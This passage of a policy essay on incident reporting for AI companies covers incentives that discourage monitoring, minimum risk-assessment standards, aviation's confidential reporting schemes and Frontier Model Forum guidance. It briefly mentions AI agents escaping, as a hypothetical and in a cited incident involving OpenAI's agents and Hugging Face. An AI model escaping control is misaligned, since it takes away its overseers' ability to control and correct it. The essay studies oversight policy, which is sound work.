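Reporting duties may discourage companies from looking for incidents. Suppose a company's agents cause ten reportable incidents, and each report costs it £500,000 in legal fees and lost sales. With good monitoring, the company finds nine and pays £4.5 million. Without monitoring, it learns only of the two that outsiders notice and pays £1 million. The duty therefore adds £3.5 million to the cost of monitoring. An extra fine of £1.75 million for each incident that an outsider finds first would cancel this out, assuming that a company with good monitoring would have caught both of those incidents itself.

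Arnold and Llerena see a similar danger in reporting duties that depend on a company's own risk assessments. If the law sets no minimum standard for these assessments, a company can reduce what it has to report by assessing less. They recommend minimum requirements, and would let companies combine and anonymise some of their reports.

Aviation instead made reporting safer for the person who reports. In 1975 the US aviation regulator set up a scheme for pilots to report mistakes, but pilots distrusted it because the regulator could also punish them. The next year NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over collecting the reports, and it removes the names from them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Denmark went further in 2001 by making reports compulsory but confidential and free from punishment. Its air traffic control service received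 more than 900 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. Flying is very unlikely to have become that much more dangerous in a year, so most incidents of this kind must previously have gone unreported.

Airlines compete hard, so the aviation schemes show that safety reporting can survive in a competitive industry. They are weaker evidence that it would work for AI companies, because a pilot who reports a mistake has no business to lose. An AI company that reports an escaped agent may lose customers to a competitor that never checked for escapes. Confidential reports from individual employees would be closer to the aviation model than reports from the company.

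The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns against deadlines too short for proper analysis, and against rules under which sharing a warning with other companies accidentally triggers a duty to report. The forum represents large AI developers, which would have to comply with such rules, so it has an interest in keeping them light. A company could meet a short deadline by sending a brief notice first and the analysis later. The forum also cautions that a duty to report is no substitute for the ability to respond. That is hard to dispute, since a report filed on time, on the 15th day, would have reached California long after the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face had ended.
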